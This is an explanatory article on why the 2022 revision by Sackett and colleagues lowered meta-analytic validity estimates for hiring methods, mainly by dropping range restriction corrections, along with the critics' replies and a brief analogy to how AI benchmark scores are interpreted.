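# What the revision of personnel selection validity estimates teaches AI evaluators

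## What does a validity estimate measure, and what changed in 2022?

Employers choose among applicants using methods such as ability tests, interviews, samples of the work itself and personality questionnaires. Since the first decade of the twentieth century, industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have tried to find out which of these methods identify the people who go on to do the job well. They usually report a method's validity, which is the correlation between scores on it and a current or later measure of job performance. A validity of 0 means that scores have no linear relationship with performance, and a validity of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. Even generous estimates rarely put a single method much above .5.

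Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of the field's accepted validities were too high. They cut the estimate for cognitive ability tests from .51 to .31, mainly because they rejected a statistical correction that earlier researchers had applied to the raw results. They admitted that they had used and taught the same methods.

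### How psychologists validate a hiring method

A validity study needs two scores for each person, one from the selection method and one for job performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a book on measuring soldiers' job performance, gives an invented example of 400 people. Performance is unacceptable for 47 of the 100 people with low test scores and 2 of the 100 with high scores. It is above average or better for 13 of the low scorers and 45 of the high scorers. The correlation between test scores and performance is .40, which the Council considered not unusual for a real study. An employer who hired on the test would still have rejected 2 low scorers who turn out to be superior performers.

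Psychologists call the performance measure the criterion, and everything else in the study depends on it. Employers want to predict a person's whole contribution to the job, but nobody can count that directly, so researchers use something they can record. The National Research Council described two ways in which this substitute goes wrong. A criterion is contaminated when irrelevant things influence it, such as a worker's appearance affecting a supervisor's rating. It is deficient when it leaves out part of the job. Grades from military training can have both faults because they come largely from written tests, which may give verbal ability more weight than it has in the job and may leave out the handling of equipment.

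In most hiring research, the criterion is a supervisor's rating of overall performance. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. Criterion reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that is not measurement error, and researchers usually estimate it from how closely two raters agree. Meta-analysts most often assume a reliability of .52 or .60, and so treat 40 percent or more of the variance in ratings as measurement error.

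Studies also differ in whom they test and when. A concurrent study tests people already in the job and compares their scores with their present performance. A predictive study tests applicants and measures their performance later. In some predictive studies the employer never sees the scores, or ignores them when hiring. In others the employer uses the test under study to hire, so applicants who do badly on it never get a performance rating. Most studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the U.S. Employment Service studied for decades, were concurrent. In the rest, the Service tested applicants at its own offices and withheld the scores from employers. No one in either kind of study was hired because of their scores on the battery.

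The difference can show up in raw results. In *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) sorted 366 correlations from 99 articles by study design. The average correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies that did not use the test for hiring, and .26 in studies where employers had hired on the test. These groups also differed in tests, jobs and criteria, so design alone may not account for the gaps. Still, the order is what one would expect if hiring on a test removes some of the evidence that it works.

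Concurrent studies require no waiting, and they make up most of the literature. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a less technical account of their revision, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the share of concurrent studies at about 80 percent across meta-analyses.

### From single studies to one estimate

A typical validity study covered only 40 to 70 employees. With 55 employees and a true correlation of .25, chance alone will spread the results of repeated studies from about 0 to about .5. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists attributed this spread to real differences between workplaces. They believed that the same test worked in one firm and failed in another that was hiring for much the same job.

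Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged that belief in the late 1970s. They argued that most of the disagreement came from small samples and other statistical defects, and they developed a form of meta-analysis to deal with these problems. Patrick Gavan O'Shea and Adrienne Fox Luscombe describe the usual steps in an article for SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology: choose a question, collect the relevant studies, adjust their correlations for known defects, and combine the results. The combined figure is far steadier than any one study's, but here it depends heavily on the adjustments.

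Observed validity is the correlation in the people studied, before any adjustment. Operational validity is the estimated correlation among all applicants, corrected for measurement error in the criterion but not in the test. Applicants are the target population, the people the estimate should describe. The test's error is left in because an employer has to hire with the imperfect test it has, whereas noise in a supervisor's ratings only makes it harder to see how well the hiring went.

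Researchers usually make two corrections to the observed figure to get the operational one. The first allows for unreliable performance ratings, which lower the correlation. The second allows for range restriction, a narrower spread of test scores among the people studied than among applicants. If everyone in a study scored fairly high, the differences between their scores are small and predict little, even when the test would separate good applicants from bad ones well.

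Both corrections need information that most studies do not report, so meta-analysts tend to take values from the studies that do report it and apply them to the whole collection. They call such a set of values an artifact distribution. The dispute over the 2022 revision is largely about whether the studies that supplied the range restriction values resembled the rest.

The corrections raised the validity estimate for cognitive ability from an observed average of .28 to the published .51, so they account for nearly half of the published figure.

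### The 1998 summary and the 2022 revision

That .51 became famous through *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which condensed 85 years of research into a table of 19 selection methods with an average validity for each. Work samples, in which an applicant might repair a series of faulty motors, scored slightly higher than cognitive ability tests, but they cost more and suit only people who already know the trade. Schmidt and Hunter therefore treated the ability test as the main instrument and judged every other method by how much validity it added. Adding a work sample to the ability test raised validity from .51 to .63.

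The .51 figure had a narrower basis than its later use suggests. It came from Hunter's analysis of 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, covering over 32,000 employees, and applied to jobs of medium complexity. The estimate was .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for completely unskilled jobs. The summary table listed only .51 because medium-complexity jobs made up 62 percent of U.S. jobs. It also gave only corrected averages, so readers could not see how much the corrections had contributed or how widely results varied between settings. By 2023 other works had cited the article more than 6,500 times.

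The revision kept the ranked table but changed many of the numbers. The table below lists six of the most familiar methods. The fourth column gives the validity that, according to the revised analysis, an employer can expect to exceed in nine out of ten settings. The last column expresses each average as a probability.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings (2022) | Chance that an above-median scorer performs above the median, 1998 and 2022 |
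|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 | 67%, 64% |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 | 66%, 63% |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 | 68%, 61% |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 | 67%, 60% |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 | 63%, 60% |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 62%, 56% |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers by a fixed procedure. In an unstructured one, the interviewer improvises and forms a general impression. Employers use integrity tests to screen out people likely to steal, fight or drink at work, though the tests also predict overall performance.

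The reductions in the table have different causes, so together they do not measure the size of one statistical error. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates for cognitive ability and unstructured interviews because of doubts about range restriction. The estimates for work samples and integrity tests fell because they used other meta-analyses with lower results.

The ranking of methods changed less than the estimates did. The five strongest methods from the old summary that the team could re-examine all stayed near the top, though cognitive ability and integrity now tied for fifth place. The average for the top five dropped from .49 to .37. Structured interviews moved into first place, which contradicted what O'Shea and Luscombe describe as one of the field's fundamental truths, that nothing predicts work performance better than cognitive ability. Some practitioners told the team they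 were relieved, because their own validation studies had never produced the large figures in the literature and they had wondered what they were doing wrong. Other researchers have objected that the new estimates correct too little.

### What the figures mean to an employer

A formula that William Dunlap published in 1994 converts a validity into a probability, which is easier to picture than a correlation. It assumes that test scores and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. A person above the median on the test is then also above the median in performance with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity and the angle is in radians. This probability is 50 percent at a validity of 0, about 67 percent at .51 and about 60 percent at .31. It is also the probability that, of two people drawn at random, the one with the higher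 test score performs better, as Wuensch (2015) explains in *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic.

By this measure, an employer using a cognitive ability test would get one comparison in three wrong even under the old validity figure, and two in five under the new one. A test with that error rate can still be worth using if a firm hires many people, because small advantages add up. Schmidt and Hunter estimated the gain per hire by multiplying the validity by the standard deviation of workers' output in dollars and by the average standardized test score of those hired. For a job paying $40,000 a year, they put that standard deviation at at least $16,000. If an employer hires the better-scoring half of applicants, a validity of .51 implies about $6,500 more output per hire per year than hiring at random, and a validity of .31 implies about $4,000. The estimated benefit falls by 39 percent,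 the same proportion as the validity.

Few employers rely on one method, and the revision has less effect when methods are combined. Sackett and colleagues compared all possible combinations of one to five common methods, using an earlier set of validities and then their own, and the average validity fell from .51 to .47. The cognitive ability test's contribution fell much more. Leaving it out of a set of six methods cut the combined validity from .66 to .46 with the earlier values, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones. An employer could now reasonably ask whether the test is worth including, especially since it shows the largest average score gap between Black and White test takers of any method in the revised table.

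Validity also varies between workplaces, which an average doesn't show. Structured interviews have the highest average, .42, but the middle 80 percent of settings range from .18 to .66, so they are a riskier choice than the average suggests. A cautious employer might prefer empirically keyed biodata, a questionnaire about a person's background that is scored by which answers have been associated with good performance. Its average is lower, at .38, but its validity should exceed .26 in nine settings out of ten.

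### The similar problem in AI evaluation

People who evaluate AI systems also measure one thing in order to learn about another. They usually use a benchmark, a set of tasks that different models attempt under stated conditions. A grader, which may be a suite of automatic tests, a person or another model, decides whether each output counts as a success. The evaluators then report a headline figure, such as the percentage of tasks solved. That figure describes results on one set of tasks, with one grader and one arrangement of prompts and tools. Readers tend to assume it also describes what the model will do in an office or a laboratory, much as an employer might assume that .51 applies to its own applicants. Predicting performance in use from a test result requires some adjustment, which an evaluator may calculate or a reader may make without noticing, and the adjustment can be wrong if the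 evidence behind it comes from unlike cases. The psychologists' formulas can't be applied to benchmarks unchanged, however, because a benchmark score is usually a success rate, while a validity is a correlation across people. A high score does not by itself show that the benchmark predicts anything.

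## How does a range restriction correction work, and why were earlier ones too large?

John Hunter arrived at the validity estimate of .51 for cognitive ability tests in a 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery. He first raised the observed average from .28 to .36 by correcting for measurement error in supervisors' ratings, then from .36 to .51 by correcting for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues kept the first correction and discarded the second. They rejected Hunter's estimate of how much more widely test scores vary among applicants than among the workers studied, which he had used in one of the correction formulas. They did not dispute the formulas themselves, which date from 1903 and 1904.

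### Correcting for error in the ratings

Think of a supervisor's rating as the worker's actual performance plus a random error. The error widens the spread of the ratings, but because it is random it has no relationship with test scores, and so it dilutes the correlation between the two. The lower the criterion reliability, the greater the dilution, and researchers undo it by dividing by the square root of the reliability:

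corrected r = observed r / √(criterion reliability)

The correction divides by the square root of reliability because reliability is a share of variance, while a correlation depends on standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. At a reliability of .60 the divisor is .775, so every correlation rises by 29 percent, and Hunter's .28 becomes .36. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) raised its average validity for interviews from .11 to .14 in the same way.

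Hunter took the .60 from a general survey of research on performance measures, because the battery's own studies had little evidence on reliability. The National Academies' *GATB Validities*, a chapter of a 1989 review of the battery, found only four studies that had compared two raters. Most of the studies that reported any reliability had asked one supervisor to rate the same workers twice, about two weeks apart. That method gave an average reliability of .86, but a supervisor who remembers the first rating can repeat it. The review committee recommended .80 as a cautious value, which raises correlations by 12 percent. Other meta-analysts have used .52, which raises them by 39 percent.

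Sackett and colleagues kept a reliability of .60 for any meta-analysis without its own reliability data. They noted that raters agree more about simple jobs (.60) than complex ones (.48), and that more of the validation research covers simple jobs. They and Hunter used the same value for the battery, so the reliability correction did not contribute to the fall from .51.

### Correcting for a narrowed range

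The correction for range restriction compares the spread of test scores among applicants with the spread among the workers studied. The U ratio is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the workers' standard deviation. A U of 1 means no restriction, and a U of 1.5 means the applicants' standard deviation is 50% larger.

The simplest case is direct restriction, in which the employer hired people based on the test under study. An employer who hires high scorers cuts off the left-hand part of a plot of job performance against test scores for all applicants. If a straight line fits the full plot and the points scatter around it equally at all score levels, the line through the remaining points has the same slope and the same scatter around it, and only the spread of test scores shrinks.

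That is enough to derive the formula. In any group, r/√(1 − r²) equals the slope times the standard deviation of test scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. Going from the hired workers back to all applicants multiplies the standard deviation of test scores by U and changes nothing else. If R is the correlation among applicants, then R/√(1 − R²) = U × r/√(1 − r²), and solving for R gives:

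R = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Hunter's U was 1.5. With r at .36, the top of the fraction is .54 and the bottom is about 1.08, so the corrected validity is about .50. Hunter reported .51. The correction for rating error had added .08, and the range restriction correction added about .15. The rating correction goes first because its reliability value describes the hired workers whom supervisors rated.

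The formula doesn't test whether U is right. It corrects the same .36 to .39 if U is 1.1 and to .55 if U is 1.7. An analyst who has measured both standard deviations has good reason to trust the result, but most meta-analysts have measured only one.

### Why hiring on another measure narrows the range so little

The workers in a concurrent study already had their jobs when they took the test, so the employer had chosen them in some other way, perhaps by interview. Any narrowing of test scores is then indirect restriction, which happens only because the interview and the test overlap. Sackett and colleagues rested their argument on three propositions about such studies:

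- The employer almost certainly did not hire the workers on the test under study.
- Whatever the employer did use is rarely a close match for that test.
- Hiring therefore narrowed the spread of test scores only slightly.

The claim about how workers were chosen follows almost from the definition of a concurrent study, but the claim about a close match is empirical, and new evidence could overturn it. Sackett and colleagues searched the literature for correlations between selection methods and found none much above .50. Cognitive ability correlates about .30 with structured interviews, .38 with unstructured ones, .48 with job knowledge tests, .50 with biodata, and on average around .10 with personality measures. They allowed for exceptions, such as a firm that hired on a paper ability test and now wants to validate a computerized one, but thought it implausible that such studies make up most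 of any meta-analysis, at least among those that predate recent testing technology.

The last proposition is arithmetic. Take applicants whose test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the employer hires the top half on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired drops to .60, and U is 1.67. Now let the employer hire the top half on an interview that correlates .50 with the test. Interview scores narrow to .60, but the effect on test scores is much weaker:

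restricted SD of the test = √(1 − ρ²(1 − s²))

Here ρ is the correlation between the interview and the test among applicants, and s is the restricted standard deviation of the interview. With ρ at .50 and s at .60, the result is .92, so U is only 1.09.

The difference arises because interview scores that correlate .50 with the test account for only a quarter (.50 squared) of the variance in test scores, and selecting on the interview doesn't reduce the other three quarters. Even if everyone hired had the same interview score, the standard deviation of test scores would still be √.75, or .87, so U could not exceed 1.15.

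The table shows how the standard deviation of test scores among those hired depends on what the employer used to choose them and how many applicants got the job. The values are for a test with no measurement error.

| Basis for hiring | 90% hired | 50% hired | 10% hired | 1% hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | .85 | .60 | .41 | .31 |
| A measure correlated .90 with it | .88 | .69 | .56 | .52 |
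| A measure correlated .70 with it | .93 | .83 | .76 | .75 |
| A measure correlated .50 with it | .96 | .92 | .89 | .88 |
| A measure correlated .30 with it | .99 | .97 | .96 | .96 |

Sackett and colleagues expected this to startle readers, because textbooks usually demonstrate direct restriction, where the effect is large. At a reviewer's suggestion, they simulated a million cases and got the same figures.

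Measurement error in real tests weakens indirect restriction further. Part of each person's test score is luck on the day, and hiring by interview cannot narrow the spread of that luck. In the example with half the applicants hired and a correlation of .50, the standard deviation rises from .92 to .93 if the test's reliability is .80, and to .94 if it is .70.

Measurement error can also make a larger correction necessary. Hiring doesn't narrow the random part of the scores, so the observed U understates how much hiring narrowed the range of people's real ability. A given observed U therefore calls for a larger correction when the test is less reliable. Hunter and two colleagues worked this out in 2006, and the resulting procedure is called Case IV. Sackett and colleagues accepted it and even used it to raise one published estimate for integrity tests from .41 to .44, because the original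 analysts had applied the direct formula where the restriction was probably indirect. Their objection to Case IV studies, as to older ones, was that the analysts took U from the wrong places.

### Where meta-analysts found their values of U

A validation report usually gives the standard deviation of test scores among the workers studied, but often omits the applicants' standard deviation. In a concurrent study, nobody measured it because nobody tested the applicants. Meta-analysts have dealt with the missing figure in five ways, and Sackett and colleagues found serious problems with how they had used each.

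The textbook method is to average U across the studies that report both standard deviations and apply that average to the whole collection. This works if the reporting studies resemble a random sample of the collection. They generally don't, because only a study that tested applicants can report the applicants' standard deviation. The values therefore come from predictive studies, where the employer may well have used the test to hire. The analyst then applies them mostly to concurrent studies, where the employer did not use it to hire.

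A 2003 meta-analysis of European ability testing by Jesús Salgado and colleagues shows the size of the problem. They had values of U for 20 of their 120 studies, averaging 1.61. Salgado later told Sackett's team that 78 percent of the studies were concurrent. The two corrections together raised the average validity from .29 to .62. In a 2005 British meta-analysis, the average validity rose from .22 to .48 with an average U of 1.67, although Salgado estimated that 80 to 85 percent of its studies were concurrent.

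Suppose, as an invented example, that validity is .40 after the correction for rating error. Studies with a U of 1.61 supply 22 percent of the data, and concurrent studies with no range restriction supply the rest. Correcting only the restricted studies raises their validity to .57, and the weighted average is then about .44. Applying 1.61 to all the studies gives about .57, an increase of .17 when only about .04 is justified. Even if the concurrent studies had some indirect restriction, with a U of 1.09, the average would rise only to about .46. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not re-estimate the European result, which Salgado and colleagues put higher than the direct formula would.

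The same practice inflated estimates less where U was small. A 1993 meta-analysis of integrity tests took an average U of 1.23 from 79 studies and applied it to 655, of which 76 percent were concurrent. This raised the average correlation from .29 to .34. The correction for structured interviews was larger, raising the figure from .37 to the .51 in the 1998 table. The .51 came from a meta-analysis that had U for 14 of its 245 studies, with an average of 1.47.

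Some analysts had no measured U, so they calculated it from hiring rates. If a firm hired half its applicants, they assumed it had hired the top half on the test, which gives a U of 1.67. But firms almost never hire on one test alone, and some applicants decline their offers. If one offer in five is declined, a firm that hires half its applicants has made offers to nearly 63 percent of them. Salgado told Sackett's team that 53 percent of the studies behind the European values of U had supplied hiring rates instead of measured spreads.

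College admissions provide a check on this method because colleges have scores for both applicants and enrolled students. Sackett and two other colleagues examined the SAT, an American college entrance test, at 174 institutions. The actual U averaged 1.2. The colleges admitted an average of 62 percent of applicants, and an analyst who assumed they had selected on the SAT alone would have inferred a U of 1.54. A validity of .40 would become .46 when corrected with the actual U and .56 with the inferred one.

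Other analysts have used norms, which are the scores of a large reference group that a test's publisher prints in the manual. How useful norms are depends on how closely the reference group resembles the applicants for a particular job. The match seems good for personality tests, since one study found that applicants' scores were only 4 percent less spread out than the norms. A 2012 personality meta-analysis that relied on norms reported an average U of just 1.10. Sackett and colleagues suggested that analysts check norms against any applicant data they have before relying on the norms.

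The weakest method is to assume a value. A 1993 meta-analysis of job knowledge tests used U values that a 1980 paper had made up to demonstrate a calculation. A 2014 meta-analysis of interviews came closer to good practice because it corrected predictive and concurrent studies separately, and Sackett and colleagues could find no other validity meta-analysis that had done so. For its predictive studies, it used a measured U of 1.63, which corresponds to hiring about half of applicants. It had no data for its concurrent studies, so it assumed that employers had screened out half of applicants on ability and then hired the top tenth of the rest after an interview, or 5 percent of all applicants. Sackett and colleagues saw no reason why employers should have been ten times as selective in the studies that lacked data. With these assumptions, the estimate for structured interviews rose from .49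 to .70.

Sackett and colleagues also counted how often each problem occurred in the results they reviewed. In 25 cases, they judged the published range correction inappropriate but lacked the data to replace it. They accepted the original correction in seven cases and made their own in three. Another 13 results had been published without a correction. The most common problem, found in 21 cases, was applying the same correction to both predictive and concurrent studies.

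Good data exist for some methods. A 1990 study of a biodata questionnaire had both standard deviations for every workplace it covered, so it could correct each result individually. The average U was 1.10, and Sackett and colleagues kept the study's estimate of .35.

### Hunter's workforce

Hunter's U of 1.5 came from a different kind of substitute. The battery's records contained no standard deviations for applicants, so Hunter pooled the test scores of workers in all the jobs studied and treated them as the applicant pool for each job. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) explains the calculation. The variance of the pooled group is the average variance within the studies plus the variance of the studies' average scores, and its square root serves as the applicants' standard deviation. Hunter found that the standard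 deviation in a typical study was .67 of the pooled figure, and 1/.67 is about 1.5.

The pooled group is wider than any single job's workforce because it includes the differences between occupations. Those differences matter only if people apply for jobs without regard to their abilities. The National Academies committee doubted that they do, noting that highly educated people seldom apply for minimum-wage work and young high school graduates seldom apply for middle management. Much of the narrowing that Hunter measured may have happened before anyone applied. An employer choosing among actual applicants gains nothing from how they differ from people who never applied.

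The committee tested the idea by repeating Hunter's calculation within five broad families of jobs. With all jobs pooled, the standard deviation was 53.0 points, compared with 42.2 in the average study, a ratio of .80. Within the families, the pooled standard deviation ranged from 45.6 to 49.7, and the ratios rose to between .85 and .93. U therefore fell from 1.25 to between 1.08 and 1.18. Each family still contained a great variety of jobs, so the committee expected the spread among real applicants to be even narrower. More than thirty years before the 2022 revision, it recommended making no range correction until someone had collected data on applicants.

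A later study by Sackett and a colleague partly supported Hunter. It measured applicant pools for many jobs and found that their scores were only about 10 percent less spread out than those of the whole workforce. Reducing Hunter's pooled figure by that amount would still leave a U of about 1.35. Sackett and colleagues granted that pooling with such an adjustment could work in principle.

They had a stronger reason for rejecting Hunter's result. The Employment Service kept test scores out of hiring decisions, so any restriction in its studies was indirect, and indirect restriction can hardly reduce a standard deviation to .67 of its value among applicants. To produce that reduction, employers would have had to hire about one applicant in twenty using a measure that correlated .80 with the battery's ability score. If they had hired half their applicants, the correlation would have had to exceed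 .90. Some firms may have been that selective and used a near-duplicate of the test, but it is hard to believe nearly all did.

The Employment Service later ran 264 more studies using comparable procedures, in which the restricted standard deviation was .94, a U of 1.06. With that value, Hunter's .36 would have become .38 instead of .51. The right figure for the early studies is still in dispute, since Salgado and Moscoso repeated Hunter's pooling on a larger set of reports and got ratios of .73 to .77.

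### How the estimate fell from .51 to .31

Sackett and colleagues had no value of U they trusted for cognitive ability, so they made no range restriction correction, reasoning that a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate. Leaving out the correction lowered the validity estimate from .51 to .36.

The other .05 came from a change in the data. Hunter's .36 was for jobs of medium complexity only, while the published estimates for interviews, work samples and other methods cover jobs of every kind. To make the cognitive ability estimate comparable, Sackett and colleagues used all 515 early studies, which lowered the figure to .32, and then added three more sets of results.

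| Data | Studies | People | Observed validity | Corrected for rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies of the battery, all jobs | 515 | 38,600 | .25 | .32 |
| Later studies of the battery | 264 | 38,500 | .21 | .27 |
| European studies | 93 | 9,600 | .29 | .40 |
| British studies | 12 | 2,500 | .22 | .28 |

The average of the last column, weighted by number of people, is .31. The European figure uses a reliability of .52, which Salgado and colleagues measured in their own studies, and the others use .60. The two sets of studies of the battery account for about 86 percent of the weight, so the new estimate, like the old one, mostly reflects a single set of tests.

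The exact split depends on the order of the steps, but the range correction accounts for the larger part of the fall in either order. Pooling first, while keeping Hunter's U of 1.5, lowers the estimate from .51 to about .44. Dropping the range correction then lowers it to .31. In this order, the data account for .07 of the fall and the correction for .13.

Sackett and colleagues also tested how far other reasonable choices would raise the new estimate of .31. Assuming a rating reliability of .52 instead of .60 raises it to .33. They then added the largest amount of indirect range restriction they considered plausible as an average. They assumed that every employer had hired 5 percent of applicants using a measure that correlated .50 with the test, and that the test had a reliability of .80. With this restriction, the estimate is .34 if the rating reliability is .60 and .36 if it is .52. A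 more realistic mixture, with correlations between 0 and .50 and hiring rates from 90 percent down to 1 percent, adds only about .01 to the .31.

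## Does the revised method correct too little?

The main critics of the 2022 revision accept the correction formulas and agree that most validity studies are concurrent, but they reject the claim that concurrent studies have little range restriction. If they are right, leaving out the correction made the estimate for cognitive ability too low. The two sides argued the point in three journals between 2023 and 2025, mostly without the applicants' scores that could settle it.

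### Do concurrent studies have less restriction?

Because few studies report how widely applicants' scores varied, the critics rely on an indirect comparison. If a test is equally valid everywhere and supervisors' ratings are equally reliable, two kinds of study with the same observed validity must have about the same range restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) cites two meta-analyses that found similar observed validities in concurrent and predictive studies. One was the 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, who called the results of the two designs "roughly equivalent". The other was a 1980 analysis of tests for clerical jobs.

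Sackett, Berry and colleagues defended their revision the same year in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*. They objected that the critics had quoted only half of a sentence by Schmitt and colleagues. The other half reported a validity of .26 where employers had hired on the test, compared with .30 in other predictive studies and .34 in concurrent ones. The clerical analysis could not reveal such a difference because it put both kinds of predictive study in one group.

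The 1984 averages are weaker evidence than Sackett and colleagues suggested. They presented the figures as validities of cognitive ability tests, but Schmitt and colleagues had pooled all kinds of selection methods, and only 53 of their 366 correlations came from tests of general mental ability. Three quarters of the people in the studies that averaged .30 came from a single sample of 68,616 unskilled workers, and the outcome in that sample was turnover, not performance. The pattern also fits the explanation imperfectly. Employers had not used the test to hire in either the concurrent studies or the predictive studies that averaged .30, so those two averages should be about equal. They differ by .04, which is about as large as the difference between the two predictive averages.

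Even if range restriction caused the whole drop from .30 to .26, a U below 1.2 would produce it. The older meta-analyses of ability tests corrected with values of 1.5 or more. Schmitt and colleagues could not measure restriction directly because very few of their studies reported the standard deviations.

Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, whose critique Sackett and colleagues called particularly strong, pointed out that concurrent and predictive studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery had also produced similar validities. But no employer in either kind of study had used the battery to hire. The comparison therefore shows that the delay between testing and rating makes little difference, but not what happens when an employer uses a test to hire. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had added to the confusion by writing "predictive" when they meant studies of applicants in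 which the employer used the scores.

Another doubt came from a 2023 guide to meta-analysis by Scott Morris, which Oh and colleagues quoted. Employers seldom hire on one test alone, so restriction is usually indirect in predictive studies too, and it may be no more severe there than in concurrent ones. Sackett and colleagues agreed that direct restriction is rare. They denied that this makes the two designs alike, because in a predictive study the test often belongs to the battery of measures that decides who gets the job, and any test correlates strongly with a total that includes it. For k equally weighted measures with an average correlation of ρ among them, the correlation between one measure and the total is:

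√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With ρ at .25, the result is .79 for a battery of two measures, .71 for three and .66 for four. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the two-measure total, the standard deviation of test scores falls to .78 of its value among applicants (U = 1.29). If the employer hires the top half on the other measure alone, it falls to only .98 of that value.

The same arithmetic can also support the critics' case. Employers sometimes revalidate a test they already use. Such a study is concurrent, but the workers were hired partly on that test, so the range of their scores may have narrowed as much as in a predictive study. Oh and colleagues calculated that a test correlates between .71 and .87 with a two-measure battery that contains it, depending on how closely the two measures correlate. They expect studies with such strong overlap to become more common as employers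 compare established tests with game-based or automated versions. Sackett and colleagues consider these cases uncommon in the older literature, but neither side gave a count in this exchange.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the assumptions about hiring more directly. It argues that the basis for hiring could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the test, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. The correlation matters much more than the hiring rate. In the calculations by Sackett and colleagues, hiring 30 percent of applicants on a measure that correlates .50 with the test reduces the standard deviation of test scores to .90, and hiring 10 percent reduces it about as much. With a correlation of .90, hiring 30 percent reduces it to .63. Evidence that employers hired only a small share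 of applicants would therefore change the correction little unless they had also hired on a measure that correlates highly with the test.

Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such settings exist but are unlikely to supply most of the studies in a meta-analysis. They also said that they did not oppose correcting concurrent studies in general and would correct any study that came with the necessary information. In a meta-analysis, however, the original reports often omit how the employer chose the workers.

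### How narrow was the spread in the battery's studies?

For the General Aptitude Test Battery, analysts have evidence beyond assumptions about hiring. Hunter's ratio of .67 compares the spread of scores in a typical study with the spread among workers in all jobs pooled. Its defenders argue that an analyst should correct for this gap whatever caused it. Hiring is only one possible cause. Firms also dismiss poor performers and promote good ones, and some of the best applicants decline offers. These can all narrow the spread of scores among the people who remain, but Sackett's calculations about indirect restriction cover only the hiring decision.

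The cause still matters, because the target population is the applicants for a job. Dismissals and promotions happen after people apply, so a correction should undo their effect. It should not undo the sorting of people into occupations, which happens before they apply and also widens the spread of scores in Hunter's pool. One remedy is to reduce that spread by 10 percent, in line with Sackett's 1994 study of applicants.

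Salgado and Moscoso repeated Hunter's calculation with 630 samples from 467 of the battery's technical reports. For the combination of abilities that Hunter had used, they got a ratio of .77 instead of .67. Most of the disagreement is about the standard deviation of the pool, which was 61.6 points for Hunter, 55.3 for Salgado and Moscoso and 53.0 for the National Academies committee. The standard deviations for a typical study are much closer. The ratios imply about 41 points for Hunter and between 42 and 43 for Salgado and Moscoso, and the committee reported 42.2.

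The battery's scoring scale provides a rough check. Its designers scaled each ability to a standard deviation of 20. Given the correlations among the abilities in the manual, the sum of the three abilities in Hunter's measure should have a standard deviation of about 55. That is close to the figure for Salgado and Moscoso's pool and well below Hunter's.

Sackett and colleagues applied the 10 percent reduction to Salgado and Moscoso's pool, which raised the ratio from .77 to .86, a U of 1.16. When they applied the same reduction to raw data from the newer studies of the battery, the estimated applicant pool was only 6 percent wider than the average workforce.

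The table shows what each ratio implies for jobs of medium complexity, starting from Hunter's figure of .36, which is already corrected for rating error. The last two columns use Case IV, the formula for indirect restriction, at two levels of test reliability.

| Estimate of the applicants' spread | Workers' SD ÷ applicants' SD (u) | U | Direct formula | Case IV, test reliability .94 | Case IV, test reliability .81 |
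|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's pool | .67 | 1.49 | .50 | .53 | .62 |
| Hunter's pool, less 10% | .74 | 1.34 | .46 | .48 | .53 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's pool | .77 | 1.30 | .45 | .46 | .51 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's pool, less 10% | .86 | 1.16 | .41 | .42 | .44 |
| Newer studies' pool, less 10% | .94 | 1.06 | .38 | .38 | .39 |
| No correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | .36 | .36 | .36 |

The larger set of reports and the allowance for job-specific applicants together lower the estimate from .50 to .41 when the direct formula is used. Neither change depends on Sackett's assumptions about how employers hire. That is still above .36, so the older studies give some support to the claim that the revision corrects too little. The shortfall is about .05 with the older studies' ratio and about .02 with the newer studies' ratio. For jobs of all kinds, a U of 1.16 would raise the revised estimate from .31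 to about .35.

The adjusted ratio of .86 is also easier to explain than Hunter's .67. If the test has a reliability of .80, an employer who hires half of applicants on a measure that correlates .70 with it reduces the standard deviation of test scores to .87 of its value among applicants. A weaker correlation could have the same effect if dismissals and promotions narrowed the scores further.

Oh and colleagues questioned the 10 percent adjustment because the 1994 study compared groups of applicants, while Hunter had pooled workers, who have already been through hiring. The range of scores among those workers may therefore be too narrow to begin with, and reducing it further could hide real restriction. Oh and colleagues would instead start from national norms for applicants and reduce those. Salgado and Moscoso added that the difference in the 1994 study was only 3 percent for the least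 complex jobs, so a uniform 10 percent reduction may be too large for some studies.

A pooled figure can also be too wide, because it depends on which occupations the researchers studied. A more varied set of occupations produces a wider pool even if every employer hires the same way. Differences in the mix of jobs might explain part of the gap between the older and newer studies of the battery.

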